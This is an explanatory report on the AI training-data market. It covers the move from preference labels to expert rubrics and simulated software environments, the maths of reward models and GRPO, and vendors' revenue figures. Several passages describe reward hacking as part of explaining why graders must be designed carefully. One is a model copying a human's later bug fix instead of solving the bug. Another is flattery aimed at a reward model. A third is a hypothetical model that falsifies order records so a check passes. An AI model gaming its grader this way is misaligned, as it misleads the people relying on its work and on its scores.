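# The shift in AI training data purchases from preference labels to grading rubrics and reinforcement-learning environments

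## What AI labs buy from data vendors

A large language model first learns to predict text. It can then continue almost any page plausibly, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Labs therefore put it through a second stage, post-training, which shapes how it answers and acts. Post-training needs data that mostly does not exist on the internet, such as good answers to particular requests or people's judgements of the model's own attempts. AI labs make some of this data themselves and buy much of the rest from data vendors, which sell training data or the labour of the people who make it. Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor, Turing and Handshake are among the best known. Mercor and Turing began by finding work for software engineers, and Handshake began as a jobs network for students.

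Until about 2024, AI labs mainly paid vendors to have people write answers for a model to imitate and judge which of a model's own answers was better. During 2025, vendors put increasing effort into selling detailed grading rubrics, written by professionals, and simulated software in which a model practises office work.

### Training on preferences

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork, choosing them with a screening test. They first wrote the answers they would want to see to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate those answers.

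Next, the model wrote several answers to the same prompt and a contractor ranked them. In the simplest case, the contractor picks one of two answers, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers at a time, because a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise choices. They used these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training raises the number for answers that people preferred and lowers it for those they passed over.

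The last step involved no people. The main model answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the main model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limited how far the model could move from the version trained by imitation, because without it the model would learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. After this training, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

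A preference label records which answer a person preferred but not why, so the reward model has to infer the reasons from thousands of labels and can infer the wrong ones. When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, which it had trained with preference labels, it acknowledged that the model was too wordy, partly because the human trainers had preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. It also acknowledged that this kind of training had "no source of truth". People don't always agree on which answer is better, either. In the InstructGPT project, any two contractors made the same choice about 73% of the time.

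### Rubrics, verifiers and environments

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, written in advance, for judging answers to one task. In an example on Surge AI's *Products* page, a biography of Shakespeare gains five points for tracing his path from Stratford to the Globe and loses five for missing his mystery. A more typical medical example, from an OpenAI benchmark, appears in *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 report on the data industry by Josh Dzieza and Hayden Field in The Verge. The user asks about a neighbour who has collapsed and does not respond, and an answer earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria.

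Training produces far too many answers for doctors to mark against such a list, so the labs usually have another language model, called a judge model, decide whether each answer meets each criterion. Each criterion's weight determines how much that decision counts toward the answer's score.

A program can mark some work without judgement, by running tests on a piece of code or comparing a number with the known answer. Such a program is called a verifier. A grader is anything that turns an attempt into a score, whether a program, a model or a person. A task is an instruction together with its grader.

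A model also needs a reinforcement-learning (RL) environment when its task involves more than writing an answer. The environment consists of the software and data the model works with, the actions it can take, and the effects of those actions. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at labs and environment start-ups for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of an imitation of Excel. One task might be to make a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. A single imitation can support hundreds of tasks. In programming, the environment is more often a code repository with one bug, and it supports only one task. The tests fail at the start and should pass once the model has finished. People in the industry use "environment" and "task" loosely, and vendors often sell the two together.

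A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. In training, the model makes many rollouts of the same task, and the update makes the behaviour in the better-scoring ones more likely. A task's pass rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. It matters commercially as well as technically, because a task that the model always passes or always fails provides no training signal.

All of this depends on the grader rewarding the right thing. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task's author wanted. One form is flattery that earns a high score from a reward model. Barber and Denain mention a form specific to environments, in which a model that should be fixing a bug looks up later versions of the same repository that already contain a human programmer's fix.

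### One request, sold three ways

An invented task illustrates the differences. A company ordered 40 office chairs at $120 each, but its warehouse recorded only 38 arriving. The supplier sent an invoice for 40 chairs at $125 each, a total of $5,000. The task is to check the invoice against the order and the delivery record. The correct payment is 38 × $120 = $4,560, which is $440 less than the invoice total.

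Suppose first that the lab buys preference labels. The model receives the three documents as text and writes two answers. Answer A is polite and well formatted. It notices the higher price but overlooks the missing chairs, and recommends paying $4,800. Answer B is three blunt sentences. It finds both errors and arrives at $4,560, but doesn't say what to do about the difference. An accountant reads both and picks B. The vendor delivers the request, the two answers and the choice, perhaps with a line of explanation, and the lab adds them to its reward model's training data. A hurried annotator might well have picked A, and the lab couldn't have detected the mistake from the choice alone.

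To write a rubric, the accountant lists what a good answer would contain. She does not need to see either answer. The vendor delivers the request, the documents and the first two columns of the table below, and the lab's judge model fills in the other columns.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes the price of $125 against an agreed $120 | 20 | met | met |
| Notes that only 38 of 40 chairs arrived | 25 | not met | met |
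| Gives $4,560 as the amount to pay | 30 | not met | met |
| Recommends asking the supplier for a credit of $440 | 15 | not met | not met |
| Reports no discrepancy that is absent from the documents | 10 | met | met |
| Score | 100 | 30 | 85 |

After the accountant spends an hour on the list, the judge model can use it to score every answer the model writes. But the score reflects only the criteria she thought to include. An answer that met all five and also advised the company to threaten to sue the supplier would still get 100.

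In the environment version, the vendor builds a working imitation of an accounting program and fills it with made-up suppliers, orders and a few hundred invoices. The model's only instruction is to process the new invoice for the chairs. It has to search for the order and the delivery record, and it can open, edit, hold or approve records and write to the supplier. When it stops, a program grades the rollout from the database, regardless of how the model words its report. The rollout passes if the approved payment is $4,560, a request for a $440 credit is open with that supplier, and every other record is unchanged. The system then resets for the next rollout.

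The condition about the other records prevents the model from passing by altering them. If the verifier only tested whether the invoice, order and delivery record agreed, the model could pass by changing the order to $125 per chair and the delivery record to 40 chairs, then paying the full $5,000.

### Who makes them, and what arrives

Preference labeling requires careful reading. Generalist annotators can do it for everyday conversation, but as chatbots improved, vendors had to find people who could tell good medical advice from bad. Rubrics require professionals from the start, and workers told The Verge that spending ten hours or more on a single rubric is not unusual.

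Reinforcement-learning environments require two kinds of labour. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes software engineers who build the environment, and contractors from finance, medicine or law who design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify the rubric or verifier. Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* page describes creating a realistic world full of data first, then the tools and applications, then the tasks and verifiers. Some vendors have bought companies to get the kind of labour they lacked. Mercor has a network of more than five million experts who write tasks and verifiers, and in July 2026 it acquired Deeptune, whose team had recreated hundreds of business applications over two years (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

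A reinforcement-learning environment is closer to a software product than to a data set. Scale AI advertises simulated applications that a lab can reset and inspect between runs. It says they come with defined starting conditions, a log of every action and change of state, and expert-designed verifiers that check for real changes in the system. At the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Turing showed imitations of the delivery service DoorDash and of two office programs, Zendesk and Jira, each with prompts, verifiers and starting data. Turing also sells environments without a copied user interface, in which the model calls the software directly under policies written by subject experts.

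Rubrics and environments overlap as products. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026) presents a Surge AI environment that simulates customer support at a seller of computer parts. Domain experts write both the tasks and the rubrics that determine the reward. Surge AI's *Research* page describes DAYJOB, a set of 130 long tasks in healthcare and finance that run in a self-contained software environment. An attempt passes only if the finished files meet every criterion of an expert's rubric. A contract for "environments" can therefore be largely a contract for rubrics, which makes it hard to count the two separately.

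### How the catalogue changed

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 turned preference labelling into a large business. According to *Feeding the machine*, Scale AI supplied much of the rating work and Surge AI quietly became the other major provider. The search for specialists began before anyone was selling reinforcement-learning environments in quantity. In early 2024, Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers because the labs wanted their chatbots to write code.

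In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because o1 had much more time to think during the exam. OpenAI gave few details of the training, except that results kept improving with more reinforcement learning.

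DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published its method four months later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without any human examples of reasoning. The model made 16 attempts at each question. A simple rule compared the final answer with the correct one, or a compiler ran the code against test cases. The model also received a format reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places. During training its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is better evidence than OpenAI's comparison, because it follows a single model through a single run. DeepSeek kept reward models out of this part of the training because it had found that models learn to exploit them during long training runs.

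DeepSeek still used preferences to train the final version of R1. For general requests, where no rule could settle the answer, it trained R1 against a reward model, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because more of this training risked reward hacking. Another DeepSeek model, rather than human annotators, chose the better answer in each of the 66,000 pairs behind the helpfulness scores.

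Mathematics and programming were convenient places to start because correct answers and test cases already existed in bulk. No such supply exists for invoices, let alone legal briefs. The Verge's reporters describe what followed as an attempt to fill this gap by paying thousands of lawyers, consultants and other professionals to write down what good work contains. Handshake entered the market in early 2025. By that September, Surge AI had set up a unit to build environments, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research arm. It is harder to date when vendors began selling rubrics. Contrary Research lists them among the services Surge AI offered between 2022 and 2024, but its chronology for this period is unreliable because it attributes to o1 a shift to RLHF that happened two years earlier.

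Vendors' catalogues have changed, but it is less clear whether demand has shifted away from preference labels or only grown to include the newer products. Surge AI still lists preference data alongside its environments, and its chief executive, Edwin Chen, told The Verge that the newer and older forms of training are "almost complementary to each other". If he is right, labs could buy many more rubrics without buying fewer preference labels.

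It is also unclear whether the new products are better for training. The AIME results came from problems with a single correct numerical answer, so they don't show how much a model learns from an accountant's five criteria or from a few hundred rounds in an imitation of her software. Even if it learns a lot, labs may not keep paying outsiders for the material. They can reuse an environment for later models and use language models for some of the grading, and one founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently been bringing substantially more of the work in-house.

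## What a ranking, a rubric and an automatic check tell a model

To train on preference labels, a lab has to use many thousands of individual choices to estimate scores for answers nobody has compared. The theoretical case for paying more for rubrics and automatic checks is largely that they involve less guesswork.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from the 1950s. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength and that people usually, but not always, choose the stronger of two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the form that labs use for language models:

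P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same request, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the difference between them into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the labels can't show whether either answer was good. An annotator who prefers a bad answer to a terrible one produces the same label as one who prefers an excellent answer to a good one.

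The bigger problem, which the formula doesn't solve, is that a label omits the reason for the choice. The accountant might have picked answer B because it was correct or because it was short. The reward model can separate the two reasons only if other labels do, such as one where someone chose a long, correct answer over a short, wrong one. If the correct answers in the data also tend to be long, the reward model will probably learn to reward length. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give this susceptibility to length and formatting as a reason to train on rubrics instead. They work for a vendor, Scale AI, but OpenAI had acknowledged the same problem in ChatGPT.

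### From criteria to scores

A rubric states the reasons, so the lab doesn't have to infer them. Gunjal and colleagues compute the score of an answer as

score = Σ(w × z) / Σw

where w is the weight of a criterion and z is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the scores of long and short rubrics on the same scale.

A rubric might have three criteria, weighted 5, 3 and 2. Answer A meets the first and third, so it scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. Answer B meets the second and third, so it scores (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5 and ranks below A. A lab that has rubric scores can therefore produce preference labels by comparing them.

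The separate rubric verdicts can't be recovered from a ranking. Two answers can meet or miss three criteria in 64 different combinations, and A outscores B in 27 of them, so the label "A is better" fits all 27. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a comparison combines every criterion into one verdict, which hides what was right or wrong with either answer. The rubric's total also loses information, since an answer that met only the first criterion would score 0.5, the same as one that met only the other two, but the lab still has the separate verdicts.

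An automatic check fits the same formula. Gunjal and colleagues point out that it is a rubric with a single criterion, and a program decides whether z is 1 or 0. A verifier that tests for a payment of $4,560 requires no guess about what the accountant valued, but it checks nothing else about the answer.

Another advantage of rubrics and checks, which may matter more in practice, is that the lab can apply them directly to each new answer, although a judge model will sometimes misapply a rubric's criteria. A preference label concerns two particular answers. As training changes the model, its new answers resemble the labelled ones less, and the reward model trained on those labels has to extrapolate.

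### How training uses the scores

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes a group of rollouts of the same task, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes the result, called the advantage, as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

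If 2 of 8 rollouts pass an automatic check, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. (Some implementations calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.) If all 8 rollouts pass, or all 8 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the task provides no training signal.

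This procedure discards much of the information in a rubric. It combines the judge model's separate verdicts into one number before the update, and that number does not identify which criterion an answer missed. The model can learn to meet a criterion only because answers that meet it tend to score higher over many rollouts. The algorithm also subtracts the group's mean, which removes the level of the scores, as the Bradley–Terry formula does. A criterion that every rollout meets adds the same amount to each score, so it cancels out.

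A rubric can still give partial credit. Eight rollouts that all fail a strict check might score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 on a rubric, in which case the model can learn from the better failures. However, dividing by the standard deviation means that a trivial criterion can produce a full-sized update when the answers tie on everything important. If six answers score 0.70 and two score 0.71, the advantages are again −0.58 and +1.73, the same as if six had failed outright and two had succeeded.

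### Why buyers care about difficulty

Even a task that the model sometimes passes can produce a group of rollouts with no successes. If the pass rate is 2%, the chance that 64 rollouts include at least one success is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. With 8 rollouts, it is about 15%.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a formula for the average number of rollouts it takes to get at least one success and one failure. At a pass rate of p, that average is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1. The table below applies the formula to several pass rates.

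| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group with 8 rollouts | Chance of a mixed group with 64 rollouts | Average rollouts needed for a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 1,000 |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 50 |
| 25% | 90% | over 99.9% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | 3 |
| 98% | 15% | 73% | 50 |

Fifty attempts at a task may be practical when each is a short mathematical answer, but much less so when each requires working through a simulated accounting program. Some buyers therefore specify a range of pass rates when they order tasks, and a vendor needs to run a model on a task before selling it.

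Labs can also filter out unsuitable tasks themselves, but this is an imperfect substitute for buying tasks of the right difficulty. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system that discards tasks on which all rollouts succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with mixed groups. In that experiment, the model reached the same performance sooner with the filter. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that, with groups of eight, the filter hindered further improvement after accuracy peaked at around step 75, and used considerably more computing power.

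The right difficulty also changes as the model improves. During the *DAPO* run, the number of tasks that the model always solved kept rising. Tasks that suit this year's model may be largely useless for training its successor, so labs have a reason to keep buying new ones even though they can reuse an environment indefinitely.

Grading errors also matter more on hard tasks. When one rollout in 64 succeeds, its advantage is about +7.9, so that single attempt strongly influences the update. If the true pass rate is 2% and the grader wrongly passes 2% of the failures, about half of the rewarded rollouts are failures, and training reinforces them as much as the real successes.

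Strict rubrics can make a task hard without anyone intending it. If an attempt passes only when it meets all ten criteria, and the model has an independent 70% chance of meeting each one, the pass rate is 0.7^10, or just under 3%. A vendor can raise scores by giving partial credit, but then the model can earn a high score for work that fails in one essential respect.

### What an expert can't put into words

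A rubric captures what the accountant values only if she can put it into words, which the argument so far has assumed she can. A comparison can record a judgement she can't explain, because she only has to recognise the better answer. This difference hardly matters for most invoices, but it could matter a good deal for a legal brief.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's preferences is lost when they are reduced to automatic checks and written criteria. They gathered 2.8 million texts from seven fields, along with decisions about them, such as whether a journal or conference accepted a paper, whether maintainers merged a piece of code, or whether readers voted for a story. They then used three models to predict these decisions. The first received only the results of programs that checked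 the text. The second also received a language model's judgments of the text against written criteria. The third received the text itself and learned from the decisions directly, much as a reward model does. If the third predicts better than the second, people's preferences contain something that the criteria don't cover.

In programming, mathematics, journalism and law, the worded criteria and programs together captured at least 85% of what the full model could predict. In humour, fiction and peer review they captured 61% to 85%, and some individual tasks fell below their field's range. Programs alone often did much worse, even in mathematics, where people want more from an answer than a program can confirm. On a mathematics question site, checks of formulas and proofs scored at most 0.55 at predicting which answer the asker would accept (guessing scores 0.5), while worded criteria scored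 about 0.65.

Criteria also captured more of the judgement when a few experts picked winners than when a crowd voted, and for best-of lists of stories Spangher and colleagues found no gap. This is somewhat reassuring for rubric vendors, since a lawyer who grades a memo is closer to a prize jury than to a crowd of readers. The percentages do not directly measure what vendors' rubrics miss, because language models derived the study's criteria from labelled examples, and each set had to cover a whole class of texts. A vendor's expert writes a rubric for one request and can be far more specific. Spangher and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the gap, including weak judge models and too few criteria, but they do not claim to have shown that it consists of knowledge nobody could articulate.

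*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares rubrics with pairwise choices more directly, using 30 legal tasks. An AI model wrote answers at three levels of quality, set by varying its instructions. Fifty-one lawyers then judged the answers, using an expert's rubric on some tasks and choosing between pairs on others. They put the better answer first 67% of the time when choosing between pairs and 54% of the time when scoring with a rubric, where guessing would give 50%. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

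Much of this apparently strong evidence for preference labels probably reflects length, because the better answers were generally longer. After reversing which answer in a pair was longer, Yang and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing. Without that share, the 67% would fall to about 56%, close to the result for rubrics. The correction covers only the choices, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, and a longer legal answer may well be better because it covers more. The same ambiguity affects a reward model, because a single label combines the lawyer's unexplained judgement with her liking for length.

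The rubrics in this experiment may also have been poorly suited to telling the answers apart. When two answers of different quality were compared on a single criterion, they got the same points about three-quarters of the time. The times are a poor guide to what a lab would pay, because the lawyers applied the rubrics by hand, while labs usually use judge models for this.

### Weights and conflicting aims

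Even when a rubric has the right criteria, its scores depend on how much each one counts. If the first two weights in the earlier example are swapped, so that they run 3, 5 and 2, answer A scores 0.5 and answer B scores 0.7. Training would then push the model towards B, even though the answers and the judge model's decisions are the same as before. Two competent accountants could easily disagree about those weights, and an expert who is confident about the criteria may have no good reason for choosing 5 over 3.

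Gunjal and colleagues set their weights by hand, at 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. They found that fixed weights "can be brittle" and also tried giving the judge model the whole rubric and asking it for one overall rating. This spares the expert from choosing numbers, but it leaves the weighting to the judge model, and the lab can't see how each criterion contributed to the score, which was one of the complaints about reward models.

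In *Feeding the machine*, Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer at the AI lab Cohere, rejects the idea that labs need only specify one reward function and train towards it. She argues that reinforcement learning is poor at finding solutions when there are "multiple conflicting values that need to coexist", and that handling them may take a very different method.

A weighted sum can favor a lopsided answer over a balanced one. Suppose a letter to the supplier should be frank about the mistake and also preserve good relations, and a judge model rates each aim from 0 to 1. One letter is completely frank but ruins the relationship, so it gets 1 for frankness and 0 for relations. Another is charming but never mentions the mistake, so it gets 0 and 1. A third does moderately well at both and gets 0.45 on each. If the weights add up to 1, one aim must count for at least half, so one of the lopsided letters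 scores at least 0.5 and beats the balanced letter, which always scores 0.45.

The expert can fix this particular rubric by adding a criterion that only a letter adequate on both counts can meet, but she has to anticipate the conflict and decide what counts as adequate. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the ratings for different aims separate for longer. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* explains that researchers in this field study how to combine such ratings into one number, or how to compare them without combining them.

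Pineau's objection is a good one, but it applies to preference labels too. A reward model also returns one number, and the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a single number can explain people's choices. If annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because they judge each pair by a different aim, no set of scores can put the preferred answer higher in all three comparisons. With a rubric, people can at least see the compromise between aims and argue with it, and the weights can vary by task.

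### Adding criteria as failures appear

The usual reply to these objections is that a rubric can be corrected after it is written. Suppose the accountant learns that her rubric for the chair invoice gives full marks to an answer that recommends threatening to sue, and she adds a criterion worth 30 points for not recommending this. That answer now gets 100 of 130 points, or 77%, and answer B gets 115, or 88%. The judge model can re-mark every stored answer under the new rubric. With preference labels, the lab would have to make the same correction by collecting comparisons in which an unwarranted threat was the deciding factor and then retraining the reward model.

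Adding criteria works for failures that somebody notices and can name, but it is less clear that it recovers the judgements an expert can't explain. Spangher and colleagues tested something close to this on stories from a Reddit writing forum. Going from 8 to 144 general criteria improved the prediction of readers' votes from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated that adding more would never take the score past 0.668. A model trained on the text itself reached 0.79. Removing misleading cues from the data lowered that figure towards 0.73, which was still higher. Rubrics written for individual stories might have done better than general ones.

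Long rubrics can also contain many criteria that add little. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied machine-written rubrics, most with at least seven criteria. They deleted up to three criteria at random and retrained a reward model on the rest. Its accuracy fell by at most 0.42 percentage points. A buyer who pays by the criterion could therefore be paying for many that make little or no difference.

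Comparisons may be the best way to find the criteria a rubric needs. If an expert prefers the answer with the lower score, the rubric has missed something or weighted it wrongly, even if she can't say what. Liu and colleagues ask a language model what separates the chosen answer from the rejected one in each preference pair, then turn the differences into criteria. OpenAI has described a search for rubrics that lead a judge model to make the same choices as an existing reward model, and other researchers draw new criteria from comparisons during training. A lab that works like this needs preference labels to write its rubrics.

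## Revenue, contracts and company statements

Sales of preference labels and rubrics could rise together if labs use the labels to find criteria for their rubrics. Vendors disagree about whether this is happening, and each tends to describe the market in a way that favours what it sells.

### What vendors say about the mix

Scale AI comes closest to giving a number, writing in a post introducing its environments that "nearly half" of its new data training projects involved them. The post is undated, but a copy of its author's page stored on 22 April 2026 already lists it, under the title *The Next Frontier of Data Training*. Çelebi (2025) reported the company's move into this business on 17 September 2025, in *Scale AI expands into RL environments for AI agents*, so the claim probably describes some part of the seven months between those dates.

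The claim covers only new projects, not older contracts, and a project can "involve" an environment without being mainly about one. Revenue also can't be worked out from it. If half of the new projects involve environments, they could account for a quarter of new-project revenue if each brings in a third as much as one of the others, or three-quarters if each brings in three times as much. Still, Scale seems to be acting on the claim. In a job advert, *Staff Software Engineer, RL Environments*, it calls environments "the center of gravity" of its data work for frontier labs and describes a platform for building thousands of them.

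"The era of sweatshop data labeling is over," Jonathan Siddharth, chief executive of Turing, said in *Inside The $2.2B AI Research Accelerator*, an October 2025 Sourcery interview that Turing sponsored. He said the era of the talent marketplace, a category that includes Mercor and Handshake, was over too. His complaint is mostly about vendors that deliver data without understanding a lab's research. Sourcery's accompanying outline of how labs build models still includes RLHF alongside training on checkable tasks.

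Mercor dates the change earlier. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a Mercor speaker describes a "giant transition" as the industry headed into 2024, from crowdsourced answers and preference labels to experts who build evaluations and environments. This description combines a change in who does the work with a change in what they produce. The two are separate, since a lawyer can choose between two answers as well as write a rubric.

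Edwin Chen of Surge AI calls the newer and older kinds of training "almost complementary" and told The Verge that demand is "always increasing". Surge sells both kinds, so Chen has as much reason to say this as Siddharth has to say the opposite. *Feeding the machine* also reports that labs are still buying the older types of data.

Demand for rubrics seems to be large. People in the data industry told The Verge that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for a single training run. If each rubric took ten hours, 100,000 of them would take a million hours, or about a year of full-time work for 500 people.

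### How to read a vendor's revenue

These companies are private, so most of their figures come from announcements, leaked documents and unnamed sources. The figures also measure different things. Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including the money the vendor passes on to its contractors. A run rate, which companies also call annualised revenue or ARR, is usually one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. New business is the value of contracts signed, and the revenue from them may arrive much later.

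Mercor's figures show how far a run rate can differ from actual revenue. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises financial documents obtained by the news site The Information. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop foundation models. It paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, leaving roughly $205 million. Its annual run rate in June was $2 billion, which implies revenue of about $167 million that month, compared with a monthly average of $102 million over the half-year. Mercor would earn $2 billion in a year only if its monthly revenue averaged the June level. It told investors that it expected the run rate to reach $2.8 billion by the end of the year.

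Mercor's payments to its contractors provide a rough check. According to 周 (2026), in *揭秘Mercor*, a Chinese profile of the company, Mercor disclosed in May that it was paying them more than $14 million a week. Over 26 weeks that comes to $364 million, not far from two-thirds of $614 million. The June run rate would imply payments of nearly $26 million a week. Payments may have risen very quickly, the May figure may have been out of date, or June may have included large sales that needed little contractor labour.

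One of two revenue comparisons in the summary of Mercor's documents must be wrong. The summary puts first-half revenue 70% above the same period of 2025 and also above the total for all of 2025. If the first comparison is right, revenue was about $361 million in the first half of 2025. The second comparison would then leave less than $253 million for the second half of that year, when Mercor was growing fast.

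There are at least three published figures for Scale's 2024 revenue. Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Expects to More Than Double Sales to $2 Billion* (2025) gives about $870 million, and The Information found the same figure in documents shown to investors, who had been told to expect more than $1 billion. The research firm Sacra estimates a run rate of $950 million. Kourabi and Patel give more than $1.4 billion.

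The highest figure, $1.4 billion, probably measures something other than revenue. Bloomberg's source also put Scale's run rate at $1.5 billion by the end of 2024, and a spokesman quoted by the investment firm Bond said the company had secured more than $1.5 billion in new business that year. Weinberg, in *Scale AI’s Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half*, put first-half sales at almost $400 million. To reach $1.4 billion, Scale would have needed $1 billion in the second half, or $167 million a month. That is a run rate of $2 billion, well above the $1.5 billion reported for the end of the year. With revenue of $870 million for the year, the second half averages $78 million a month, which could easily have risen by December to the $125 million that a $1.5 billion run rate implies.

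The choice of revenue measure affects reported growth even more than reported size. Sacra's run-rate figures for Scale rose by 25% in 2024, while Scale's spokesman said that revenue had grown by 160%.

The only public revenue figures for Handshake are run rates. In 2026 The Information reported that Handshake's gross annualised revenue from AI training had reached nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January. The table compares the main figures.

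| Vendor | Period | Amount | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | about $870 million | revenue for the year | Bloomberg Law |
| Scale AI | end of 2024 | $1.5 billion | run rate | Bloomberg Law |
| Surge AI | 2024 | over $1 billion | revenue for the year | *Feeding the machine* |
| Surge AI | January 2026 | close to $1 billion | run rate, outside estimate | Kourabi and Patel |
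| Turing | 2024 | $300 million | run rate | Sourcery |
| Mercor | September 2025 | $500 million | run rate | *Feeding the machine* |
| Mercor | first half of 2026 | $614 million | gross revenue for six months | 茄子 |
| Mercor | June 2026 | $2 billion | gross run rate | 茄子 |
| Handshake | November 2025 | over $150 million | run rate | *Feeding the machine* |
| Handshake | January 2026 | $550 million | gross run rate | The Information |
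| Handshake | later in 2026 | nearly $1 billion | gross run rate | The Information |

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. Surge's two revenue figures suggest no growth during a year in which its chief executive said demand was always increasing, but they come from different outside sources, and either could be off by a few hundred million dollars. Handshake's run rate more than tripled in about two months, which may be real growth or may partly reflect a switch to including contractors' pay in the figure.

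Total spending is even less certain. Investors and industry insiders told The Verge that, by their rough estimates, labs would spend more than $10 billion on data in 2025, with about five companies doing most of the spending. The five vendors in the table probably received less than half of that. Unless the estimates are too high, the rest would have gone to dozens of smaller vendors and the labs' own data teams.

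### Meta's stake in Scale

In June 2025 Meta took a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The Wikipedia article *Scale AI* puts the investment at over $14 billion, which values the company at about $29 billion. Other labs did not want a rival to learn what data they were ordering. According to Kourabi and Patel, several mostly stopped giving Scale work. Demand for Handshake's services tripled overnight, and demand for Turing's also jumped.

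This makes the revenue figures for 2025 hard to interpret. A lab that moved a preference-labelling contract from Scale to Surge would have raised Surge's revenue without buying a different product. Vendors began promoting environments at about the same time, so their revenue growth would look like the result of a change in product even if the labs had changed only their suppliers. Sourcery estimated that Scale had left $1 billion or more of revenue for others to take, and presented this as an opportunity for Turing.

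The Meta deal could explain much of the growth in late 2025, but not most of the growth after that. Scale's run rate was $1.5 billion at the end of 2024, and Mercor and Handshake together reached about $3 billion in 2026. Even if Scale had lost all of its business to these two companies, about half of their revenue would still have come from elsewhere.

Scale's interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said in September 2025 that the company was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. In its review of the year, Scale AI (2026) reported record revenue and said its data business had become profitable and did best in the second half. It gave no total, but it had told The Verge that its data and applications businesses were each bringing in nine figures. That puts its 2025 revenue between its 2024 revenue of $870 million and the $2 billion it had expected before the deal.

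In the review, Scale also reported over $1 billion in new business for 2025, compared with the more than $1.5 billion its spokesman gave for 2024. Both figures are minimums and Scale may have calculated them differently, but they suggest it signed fewer contracts. Meta may also have paid for some of the growth in the second half.

By the summer of 2026, Scale was claiming in *Scale at ICML 2026* that it "powered" 90% of the world's leading builders of generative AI models. That figure might include labs that used only one of Scale's evaluations, so the claim is compatible with Kourabi and Patel's account of labs taking most of their training work elsewhere.

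### Mercor's acquisition, breach and valuation

Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds simulated business software, on 9 July 2026. An acquisition is better evidence than a slogan because the buyer has to give something up, but the companies did not disclose the price. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, reported that Foody, Mercor's co-founder, had personally invested in Deeptune's $43 million funding round about three months earlier. Foody said that a possible acquisition was "in a lot of ways the main motivation" for investing. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, raised the resulting conflict of interest, since Foody had a stake in both companies.

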